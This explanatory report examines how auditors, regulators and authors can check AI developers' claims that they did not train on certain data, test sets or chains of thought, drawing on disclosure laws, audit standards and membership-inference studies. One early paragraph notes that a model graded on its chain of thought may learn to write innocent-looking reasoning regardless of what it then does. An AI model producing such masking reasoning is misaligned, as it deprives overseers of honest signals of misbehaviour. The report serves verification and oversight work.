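# How outsiders can verify an AI developer's claims that it did not do something

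## Why it is hard to show that something was not done

AI developers often make negative claims, which are statements that they did not do a specified thing in a specified period. A company may state that it kept a publisher's books out of its training data, that it did not train a model on the tests used to evaluate it, that it never scored a model on its written reasoning, or that it stayed under a limit on computing. Courts, regulators, customers and authors rely on these claims. The verifier, an outsider who has to check such a claim, may be an auditor, a public agency, a researcher or the owner of the books.

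The company that made the claim holds most of the evidence. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey, done for a UK government impact assessment, in which 22% of artists reported that AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. UK law does not require a developer to publish which copyright works it used. One of the problems listed in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) is how to verify that a developer did not train a model on a given dataset.

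### How developers make a model, and where a breach can happen

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns a piece of text into predictions about what comes next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development as a series of stages that often overlap. In the first stage, staff collect text, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want.

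Pretraining comes next. The model receives enormous quantities of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that follows in the text. Training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Developers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

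The result is a base model, which the developer then refines. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same kind of training on a smaller set of questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The grader may be a person, another model, or a short program that checks whether a sum is correct. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read these chains for signs of misbehaviour. Some developers promise not to grade them, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it regardless of what it does next.

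A forbidden act can occur at almost any of these points. A banned book can enter the training data through a web crawl before pretraining or a fine-tuning set afterwards. It can also influence a model indirectly through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the teacher learned from the book, the student's developer may never have handled the file. Test questions can enter by all these routes, and also as practice problems in reinforcement learning. Chains of thought are graded mainly during reinforcement learning, whereas every stage adds to the total compute. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so a claim that was true at release may later become false.

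The training stage affects what a verifier can detect. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the text in the training set, and most detection methods rely on that increase. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may reward only a correct final answer, without pushing the model towards any particular wording. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed half the questions from two mathematics competitions into the reinforcement learning data of small open models, and ran similar trials with logic puzzles. Detectors designed for the earlier stages performed close to random guessing.

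### What a clean result is worth

One piece of solid evidence is enough to refute a claim that something was not done. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* recounts a case against OpenAI over song lyrics, in which the evidence that the model had memorised the lyrics came from prompting the deployed system and did not require the company's files. If the prompts had produced nothing, the court would have learned much less, because a model can be trained on a text and still not reproduce it.

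A test that finds no violation supports the developer's claim only to the extent that it would probably have detected a violation if there had been one. The probability of detecting a real violation is the test's power, and the probability of reporting a violation when there was none is its false positive rate. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, argue that data can be evidence that a flaw is absent when the test would, with high probability, have reported the flaw had it been there. They cite the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who thought it "dangerous" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed after a test that had little chance of detecting an important error.

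Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule for updating a suspicion:

posterior odds of a violation = prior odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% suspicion is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The fraction is the chance of a clean result if the developer broke its promise, divided by the chance of a clean result if it did not. Doctors use the same quantity to interpret a negative test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* calls it the negative likelihood ratio and gives its range as 0, which excludes the disease, to 1, which has no diagnostic value.

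Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance of a violation and uses a test with a 1% false positive rate. If the test finds nothing, the odds of a violation are multiplied by a fraction, which is the chance that the test misses a real violation divided by the chance that it finds nothing when there is no violation. If the test's power is 10%, meaning it detects 10% of real violations, the fraction is 0.90/0.99, or 0.909. The odds then fall from 0.25 to 0.227, and the probability of a violation falls from 20% to about 18.5%. If the power is 95%, the fraction is 0.05/0.99, the odds fall to 0.0126, and the probability falls to about 1.2%. A press release could describe both results as "the test found no violation."

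The prior is the weak point of the calculation. A publisher and an AI company will not agree on 20%, and Mayo and Cox's approach avoids assigning probabilities to hypotheses. But the two sides can still agree on the fraction, which depends only on the test. Its inverse is the Bayes factor in favour of the developer. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) uses Bayes factors to distinguish evidence of absence from absence of evidence, for which the factor is close to 1. The factor is 1.1 for the weak test above and 19.8 for the strong one. If a verifier publishes the test's power and false positive rate, readers can apply their own priors. A reader who began at 50% would end at about 48% after the weak test and 5% after the strong one.

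A figure such as "95% power" also means little unless the verifier states what size and kind of violation it refers to. A method that nearly always detects a book the developer used fifty times may nearly always miss a book it used once.

The false positive rate matters a great deal when interpreting an alarm, though hardly at all when interpreting a clean result. With the same 20% prior, an alarm raises the probability of a violation to 96% if it comes from the strong test, but only to 71% if it comes from the weak one. The weak test catches few real violations, so false alarms make up a larger share of its alarms. A statistical alarm is a reason to look for a log entry showing that the training program opened the forbidden file, which would refute the developer's claim.

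The fractions from several tests can be multiplied together only if the tests fail independently, and tests of AI models often fail together. Suppose half of the 20% suspicion concerns pretraining and half concerns reinforcement learning, and the verifier has five tests that catch every violation in pretraining and none in reinforcement learning. Each test has 50% power overall. Five clean results rule out only the pretraining half, so the suspicion falls to 11%, or 10 / (10 + 80). Multiplying as if the tests were independent would wrongly give 0.8%. A sixth test of the same kind would change nothing. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, similarly states that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality.

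### A true declaration can still leave something out

Developers usually support a negative claim with a declaration, such as a list of datasets, a description of the training run, or a total for compute. The verifier must check that the declaration is true and also that it is complete, because a negative claim nearly always depends on nothing being left out. A developer might list forty datasets, none of which contains pirated books, but its claim not to have trained on pirated books would still be false if an unlisted dataset contained them. Reuel and colleagues point out that an audit of training data can show that a dataset is clean without showing that the developer trained on it. Aguirre and Millet (2024) write in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a provider could present a false or partial training set, and outsiders would have no way to know.

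Financial auditors check separately whether the entries in a company's books are real ("existence or occurrence") and whether anything has been left out ("completeness"). To test whether entries are real, an auditor picks some from the books and looks for the goods. To test for omissions, the auditor starts with the warehouse or the suppliers' invoices and checks whether what is there appears in the books. Sampling from a developer's own list of datasets therefore cannot reveal a dataset that is missing from the list. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. According to the US Department of Energy, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reaffirmed in 1995, four years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme, that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

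For AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four checks. They have treaties between states in mind, but the logic carries over to a company:

- The developer really did the training it declared.
- The declared training complied with the rules.
- The declared computing clusters did no large undeclared work.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

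If all four hold, no large-scale violation took place. They add that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. A verifier with a 95% chance of detecting a violation in declared training, but only a 10% chance on hidden clusters, should assume that the whole regime has about a 10% chance of catching a determined cheat.

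### What the verifier can see

How much power a test can have depends on what the verifier has in hand. Five levels of access come up repeatedly.

| Access | What the verifier can do | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send inputs to the model and read its outputs | Anything that leaves no mark on the answers |
| Token probabilities | Measure how probable the model makes each token of a chosen text | Why that text became probable |
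| Weights | Examine the model's internal calculations, modify it, compare checkpoints | The data and rewards that produced the weights |
| Records | Read training data, code, logs and grader settings | Whatever the developer never recorded or held back |
| Sites | Inspect data centres, count chips, take measurements | Places the verifier does not know about |

The levels of access are not strictly cumulative, since a verifier can have the training logs without the weights, or the reverse. Papers also define "white-box" access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term for access to the weights and internal calculations, and puts training data and source code under "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code in white-box access but typically not the training data. *AI Forensics Across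 White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data as well. If an audit summary mentions white-box access, readers therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether the auditor saw the training data.

There is also some disagreement about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least query access, because a system's answers are concrete evidence about it and reflect how it behaves in practice. This is a good argument for claims about what a model does. But a negative claim is about what a company did, possibly a year earlier, and the finished model preserves only part of that history, so for most such claims the records matter more than the model. Yet *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an outside regulator as its standard example of an investigator with only query access,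 and such a regulator typically begins work after the events in question.

### Three kinds of developer

Some false claims that something was not done are honest mistakes. A developer sets a rule and believes it followed the rule, but a software fault breaks it. For example, Anthropic repeatedly trained against its models' chains of thought by accident, which Redwood Research criticises in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Such a developer has no reason to hide the evidence, which is probably in its logs, so an ordinary search of the records can have a high chance of finding the violation.

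Other developers say they know of no test questions in their training data, but they never looked. They are sincere, but they would say the same if the data were full of test questions. Aguirre and Millet point out that even without malice, competitive pressure and the improvised nature of much AI work give developers reasons to under-report how much training and how many unplanned changes went into a model. Asking staff will not help much, since they do not know either, and the records that would settle the matter may not exist. Under the PCAOB's standard, answers from company personnel are not sufficient evidence by themselves.

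A developer that wants to conceal a violation may know which tests the verifier will run and can arrange the violation to avoid them. A test's power should therefore be judged against the best available evasion, and it may be far lower than in a laboratory trial. Suppose the 20% suspicion consists of 15 points for honest error and 5 for concealment, and a test has 95% power against error but 10% against concealment. With a 1% false positive rate, a clean result lowers the total to about 6%, and roughly six-sevenths of what is left is concealment. The clean result is strong evidence against honest error but tells the verifier little about whether the developer is hiding something.

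*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels based on much the same distinction. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks with mainly query access, largely accept the company's statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level lasts months and adds samples of training logs and interviews with staff. It can expose negligence and selective reporting of results, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. At the third level, auditors have continuous access to models, data and compute accounts for years, which should let them catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. Only the fourth level, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, is meant to withstand a well-resourced developer determined to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues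 considered the lowest level achievable immediately, the third at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

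## Word the claim so that it can be checked

An auditor can test only what the developer claimed, so small differences in wording matter. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a form set by the EU. One question is whether the company trained the model on users' interactions with it, and OpenAI ticked "No". The next is whether the company trained it on users' interactions with its other products, and OpenAI ticked "Yes" and named ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI may have meant only that the public had not used GPT-6 Astra before its release. That would be true of almost any new model, and a ChatGPT user who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on ChatGPT conversations.

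A negative claim becomes testable when it fixes five things:

- Who did not do it: the company alone, or also its subsidiaries, contractors and data vendors.
- Which act: pretraining, fine-tuning, filtering or grading. A developer can use a text to build a filter that selects other training data, and never train the model on the text itself.
- Which object: exact copies only, or also paraphrases, synthetic text derived from the original, and outputs of a model that learned from it.
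- Which period, with a start date and an end date.
- What amount counts as a violation: a whole book, a page, or a single sentence. Without this the verifier cannot state the power of any test.

### "We do not train on your data"

Developers' terms contain exceptions to this promise. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, quotes a consumer policy in which Anthropic reserves the right to train on chats "unless you opt out through your account settings". Even after a user opts out, Anthropic uses chats for "model improvement" if they are flagged for safety review or the user has reported them. Business accounts fall under other documents. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not cover data the company processes for commercial customers, such as an employer that gives its staff Claude accounts. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* likewise excludes business customers' content, which falls under contracts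 that an employee may never see.

The short promise therefore leaves open whose data it covers, whether training a safety filter counts, and what happens to text derived from a chat. A testable version, with invented figures, would be:

> From 1 January to 30 November 2026, neither the company nor any subsidiary, contractor or data vendor used any conversation from an opted-out account to pretrain, fine-tune or grade any model or to build any filter. Nor did any of them use a summary, paraphrase or synthetic text made from such a conversation for those purposes. The only exceptions are 4,120 conversations flagged for safety review and 310 that users reported.

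To check this, a verifier needs the history of each account's opt-out setting, the list of exceptions, and logs of every program that read the chat database. The verifier can then pick opted-out conversations and trace them forward into the training sets, because tracing in that direction reveals omissions.

### "We did not train on the test set"

No current law directly requires this statement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the closest rule as an EU requirement that training data for high-risk systems be as free of errors as possible. That requirement would apply only if a regulator treated test questions in the data as errors.

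The promise covers the test file, but it may not cover paraphrased test questions or practice problems that a vendor modelled on them. OpenAI states in its GPT-6 Astra filing that it may use AI models to write synthetic examples for evaluation, among other purposes. Nothing in the filing suggests that these examples imitate published tests, but a promise about the test file alone would not rule that out. Searching the training data for shared runs of words would not rule it out either. Shen and colleagues cite work in which language models reproduced a text even though the training data contained none of its original word sequences.

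A developer can also exploit a test without training on it, by using the scores to decide which checkpoint to release. On a 500-question test, a model that truly gets 60% right has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If the developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints and publishes the best score, that score will be about 4 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. Checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A better claim is:

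> Up to the model's release on 1 October 2026, none of the test's 500 questions or answers appeared in any data that the company or its vendors used at any stage of training, including reinforcement learning problems. A question or answer counts as having appeared if the data contains a run of 13 words from it, or a paraphrase or translation of it that two of three reviewers recognise. Staff ran the test once, on the released model.

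Checking this version requires the full list of datasets, the matching program and its output, the vendors' files, and a log of every run of the test.

### "This model is below the threshold"

Some laws attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ on pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁴ on running another model to write synthetic training data. The first two items add up to 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit, and all three come to 11.5 × 10²⁴, which is over it. The promise also leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's base model must count the compute that went into the base, and whether training after release counts. The developer should give the parts separately:

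> As of 1 December 2026, the company, its contractors and the maker of any base model had together used at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train this model at all stages, and at most 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate its synthetic data. These totals exclude abandoned runs.

A verifier can apply whatever legal definition is in force to those parts and check them against job logs, chip-hours and cloud bills. Public filings are of little help. On the EU form, a developer reports the amount of text in one of three bands, the highest of which is over 10 trillion tokens, and does not report compute.

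### What California and the EU make developers state

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve items, among them the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection and first use, and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The legal database AGORA reproduces the current text in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, noted that it was unclear whether a general phrase about a large body of internet text would be enough.

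OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens", lists data that "may be protected by copyright" among their contents, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. In its EU filing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that others collected, but OpenAI does not explain this in either document.

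Outsiders can easily test whether a disclosure is complete by comparing what a developer tells different regulators. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, checked Anthropic's California filing against the statute. The filing described Anthropic's datasets as "billions of tokens", but Anthropic later told the EU that the training data for Claude Opus 5 alone had more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Johnston also found that the California filing didn't mention the printed books Anthropic had obtained and scanned, though these might count as third-party data if an outside company did the scanning. Anthropic's EU filing does list "acquired physical texts".

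The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that this duty has covered new models since 2 August 2025, that most older models have until August 2027, and that the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The template for the summary is more specific than California's list, with fields for large public datasets, the names of web crawlers, user data, and the models that produced synthetic data. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that modifies another's model reports only the data it added. A verifier may therefore have to follow a chain of summaries back to the original model.

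The template also calls for the top 10% of crawled domain names. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether this meant 10% overall or 10% for each type of content. OpenAI listed categories such as "legal and government resources", and Anthropic mentioned domains ending in .com, .org and .net. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, Trinity College Dublin, 2026) found that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Most providers also cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used, so website owners cannot check whether their pages were in it.

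In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training data summary from any leading developer. Developers have since filed many more summaries. The Dublin group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to lack a required one. It grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 C and D+. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets A and A+, so a detailed summary is feasible, at least for a developer with few secrets to protect. According to the tracker, the AI Office is investigating compliance.

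### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argued in January 2026 that even better filings would not give a verifier enough evidence. They identify three mistaken assumptions behind disclosure laws.

The information a law requires developers to disclose may not serve the law's purpose, a mismatch that Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. For example, an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book needs what they call membership access, which lets the author submit the text and receive a yes or no. No current policy mandates this, and a verifier would still need the training data to check that the answers were correct.

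An enforcement gap arises when the law requires disclosures but nobody makes sure they are accurate. Shen and colleagues use the example of US nutrition labels, a common model for AI disclosure. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that the vitamin A and C content was wrong on the labels of 48% of products. It later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two injunctions over misleading labels. Inspectors could test a food to check its label, but no comparable test of a finished model recovers the list of its training data. Breaching the EU Act's transparency rules can cost a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with at most $2,500 per violation under the California law most likely to apply. An honest disclosure could expose the developer to a far more expensive copyright suit.

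Disclosure may change nothing, a problem that has been called the impact gap. Customers have no alternative if every good model learned from the same web pages, and companies can comply while revealing little. After US law required labels to declare sesame, food makers reported it more often, because over-reporting carried less risk than leaving it out. An AI developer can similarly state that its data "may include" copyrighted work, a claim that no evidence could refute.

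### The developers' case for secrecy

In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI's main example is that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. xAI also argues that the law is too vague, compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

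Naming a dataset could plausibly harm a developer, but the law may not require that much detail. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company with a secret method of filtering data could disclose that it filters without revealing how. California argues that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. The secrecy argument is also weaker against a narrow negative claim, because "We did not use this publisher's books" reveals much less to a rival than a list of everything the developer did use.

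A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case proceeds, so the duty to publish remains in force. The judge found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that ruling on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

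### When a false claim is itself unlawful

A developer can break the law by making misleading claims about its training, even if the training was lawful. Under US Federal Trade Commission policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent. A literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out something important, so "we do not train on your data" on a sign-up page could be unlawful if the exceptions appear only deep in a privacy policy.

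The Commission also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. A developer could therefore be liable for telling customers, without checking, that its training data contain no test questions, even if the claim is true. Vaguely praising its own practices is much less risky, so company lawyers have a reason to resist all five elements.

Shen and colleagues describe how others can also sue, within limits. The federal Lanham Act lets competitors sue over deceptive claims that harm them, and the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under it over a pomegranate drink. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, but private parties must show that they lost money and can obtain only an injunction or restitution. An author suing over a missing AB 2013 disclosure may have to show harm from the failure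 to disclose, since harm from the training itself would not be enough.

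## Test the finished model for traces of the data

When a developer says it did not train on a text, a verifier can look for signs of that text in the finished model. Training on a text raises the probability that the model assigns to it, and membership inference tries to detect this rise. Researchers call a text in the training data a member and any other text a non-member. Most tests need token probabilities. Anyone can compute these from published weights, but commercial services often withhold them.

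### How membership inference works

The loss test measures how badly, on average, the model predicted the tokens of a text:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens. Suppose the model gave the five tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.2. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.125, so the loss is 1.125. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the verifier classes the text as a member of the training data.

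Loss is an unreliable sign of whether a model trained on a text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A model can have a low loss on a cliché it never trained on and a high loss on a page of chemistry it did train on.

Min-K% uses only the K% of tokens that the model found least likely, on the theory that an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones. If S is that set of tokens, the score is:

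Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

With K set to 40, S contains the two tokens with probabilities 0.05 and 0.2, and the score is −2.30. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for difficulty directly. The verifier trains many reference models similar to the target, some with the text and some without, and records each one's loss on it. A normal curve fitted to each group shows how common any given loss is, and the score compares the two curves at the target model's loss:

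Λ(x) = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

Suppose the losses average 1.10 in the reference models trained on the five-token text and 1.30 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The target's loss of 1.125 is then about 4.5 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it did not. Now suppose the text were easier, with averages of 0.80 and 1.00. The same loss would be about 90 times as likely if the target had not trained on the text as if it had, but the loss test would give the same result in both cases.

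Researchers report a test's accuracy in two ways. The first is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The second is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of members the test flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of non-members. This share, called the test's power, can be very low even when the AUC is fairly high.

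### How well the tests work on pretraining data

The tests that need little compute barely work. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried six of them, including the loss test and Min-K%, on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and order are public. It used a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, and compared texts the model had already processed (members) with texts still to come (non-members). Because the developer had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no test had an AUC significantly above 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, the tests found between 0.6% and 2.5% of members.

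Reference models help, but training them takes a lot of computing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack. For targets trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference, so more computing would probably not have helped much.

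Repeating the data made it easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 after the single pass and 0.744 after the two passes. In a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, detection did not show the same gains at very low false positive rates, where results were sometimes worse after later passes than after earlier ones.

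*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the trace a single exposure to a document leaves in a model. The researchers reran a late, 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before the rerun, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random to insert. They used the model from the Institute's own run as a reference. Because that run used the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents, the reference model was closer to the target than any a real verifier could expect to have.

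For documents inserted once, the best test without a reference model had an AUC of 0.566, and no such test found more than 1.6% of them at a 1% false positive rate. With the near-perfect reference, the AUC rose to 0.767, but the test still found only 3.8%. Training had slightly raised the probability of nearly all the inserted documents, without making any group of them stand out. Correcting for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%, although it was only 12.5% for full scientific papers.

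Power increased with repetition here too. The basic test with the near-perfect reference found about 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level.

Most of the evidence remained after the later stages that turn a base model into a chat assistant. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the Institute's full recipe for those stages, and 89% of the average effect was still there. Further training on other text erased more of it, and documents inserted early in the run had at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end.

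### Why earlier results looked better

Many earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8. The researchers usually did not know what was in the training data, so they sorted texts by date. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. An article about an event in 2023 is easy to recognise as recent without consulting any model. Wang and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, who trained a simple word-count classifier on these articles. Without access to the language model, the classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far better than the best membership test on that benchmark.

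Removing duplicates can create a similar artefact. If researchers delete non-members that overlap with the training set but leave overlaps within each group, the two groups will contain different mixtures of text. On some splits prepared this way, a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.86. Anyone assessing a strong membership result should therefore check whether a classifier with no access to the model can do as well.

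### Fine-tuned models reveal more

Fine-tuning uses much smaller datasets than pretraining and often repeats them, so it leaves stronger traces. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The test uses only the tokens in a text that the fine-tuned model did not rank first. Some of these tokens have a higher log-probability under the fine-tuned model than under the base model, and others have a lower one. The test adds up the increases and divides them by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

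They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, for three passes over 10,000 short passages of Wikipedia text. At a 1% false positive rate, the test identified 66.3% of the training passages, compared with 17.5% for the best previous method. On news articles, it identified 82.6%. That figure fell to 1.5% when they fine-tuned the same model on the same articles with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For Llama 2, a much larger model, using LoRA reduced the rate from 99.0% to 17.6%.

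Membership inference could help check a promise such as "we did not fine-tune on opted-out conversations" if the verifier has the base model and knows how the developer fine-tuned it. A developer that wanted to hide a violation could greatly weaken the test by fine-tuning with LoRA, and could justify that choice on ordinary engineering grounds.

### Can a verifier know the false positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can support an accusation against a commercial developer. To show that a result is unlikely to be a false alarm, the accuser needs this quantity:

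false positive rate = Pr(the test flags x | the developer trained the model on the same data without x)

The false positive rate for x is the probability, over repeated training runs without x, that the test wrongly identifies x as training data. An outsider cannot measure this rate because they have only one model, do not know the rest of its training data and cannot afford to retrain it. Running the test on other texts known to be absent from the training data measures something else. Suppose half of all training runs without x would by chance produce a model with an unusually low loss on x, while other unseen texts never get a low loss. The false positive rate for x is then 50%, but testing the other texts would give an estimate of zero.

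Zhang and colleagues also reject the usual ways of finding comparable non-members. Texts published after the model's training cutoff differ from earlier ones in subject and style. A verifier can reduce the difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but if the developer collected that source a year earlier, none of the texts are members. An author could compare a published book with its unpublished drafts, but other people write about the published version. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that use the name.

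Later work has partly answered the objection by showing that a verifier can train a good substitute for the missing model when the training recipe is public. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the near-perfect reference's advantage over chance, measured by AUC. But they had the exact data mixture, which closed developers keep secret, and a verifier who had obtained it could search it for the disputed text.

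Other researchers try to limit the share of false accusations among all the texts a test flags. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) add such a guarantee to existing tests, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) pursues a similar aim for language models. A guarantee about a whole set of flagged texts is weaker than the known error rate for one particular text that Zhang and colleagues demand. It can also leave a test with almost no power. When Banaei and colleagues applied a standard procedure of this kind, with a 5% limit and one threshold for all documents, the basic test identified no members, even in pools where half the documents were members.

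The argument concerns accusations, but clean results have a similar problem. Their value depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects the text when the developer did train on it. Measuring that directly would require repeating training runs that included the text, which an outsider cannot do either. Outsiders can partly address this by running the test on similar texts that the developer admits using. A clean result on the disputed text means little if the test misses most of the admitted ones, and more if it finds most of them. Even then, the developer may have repeated the admitted texts more often in training, which would make them easier to detect.

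### How little a clean result changes

The table applies the odds rule from the start of this report to the published rates to show how much a clean result should lower suspicion. It starts from a 20% suspicion and uses a 1% false positive rate throughout. Every row from Banaei and colleagues except the first uses the near-perfect reference model.

| Study | Setting | Power | Suspicion after a clean result |
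|---|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues | Seen once, no reference model | 1.6% at most | 19.9% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Seen once, basic test | 3.8% | 19.5% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Seen once, noise correction and separate thresholds | 31.4% | 14.8% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Scientific paper seen four times | 41% | 13.0% |
| Banaei and colleagues | Scientific paper seen eight times | 79% | 5.0% |
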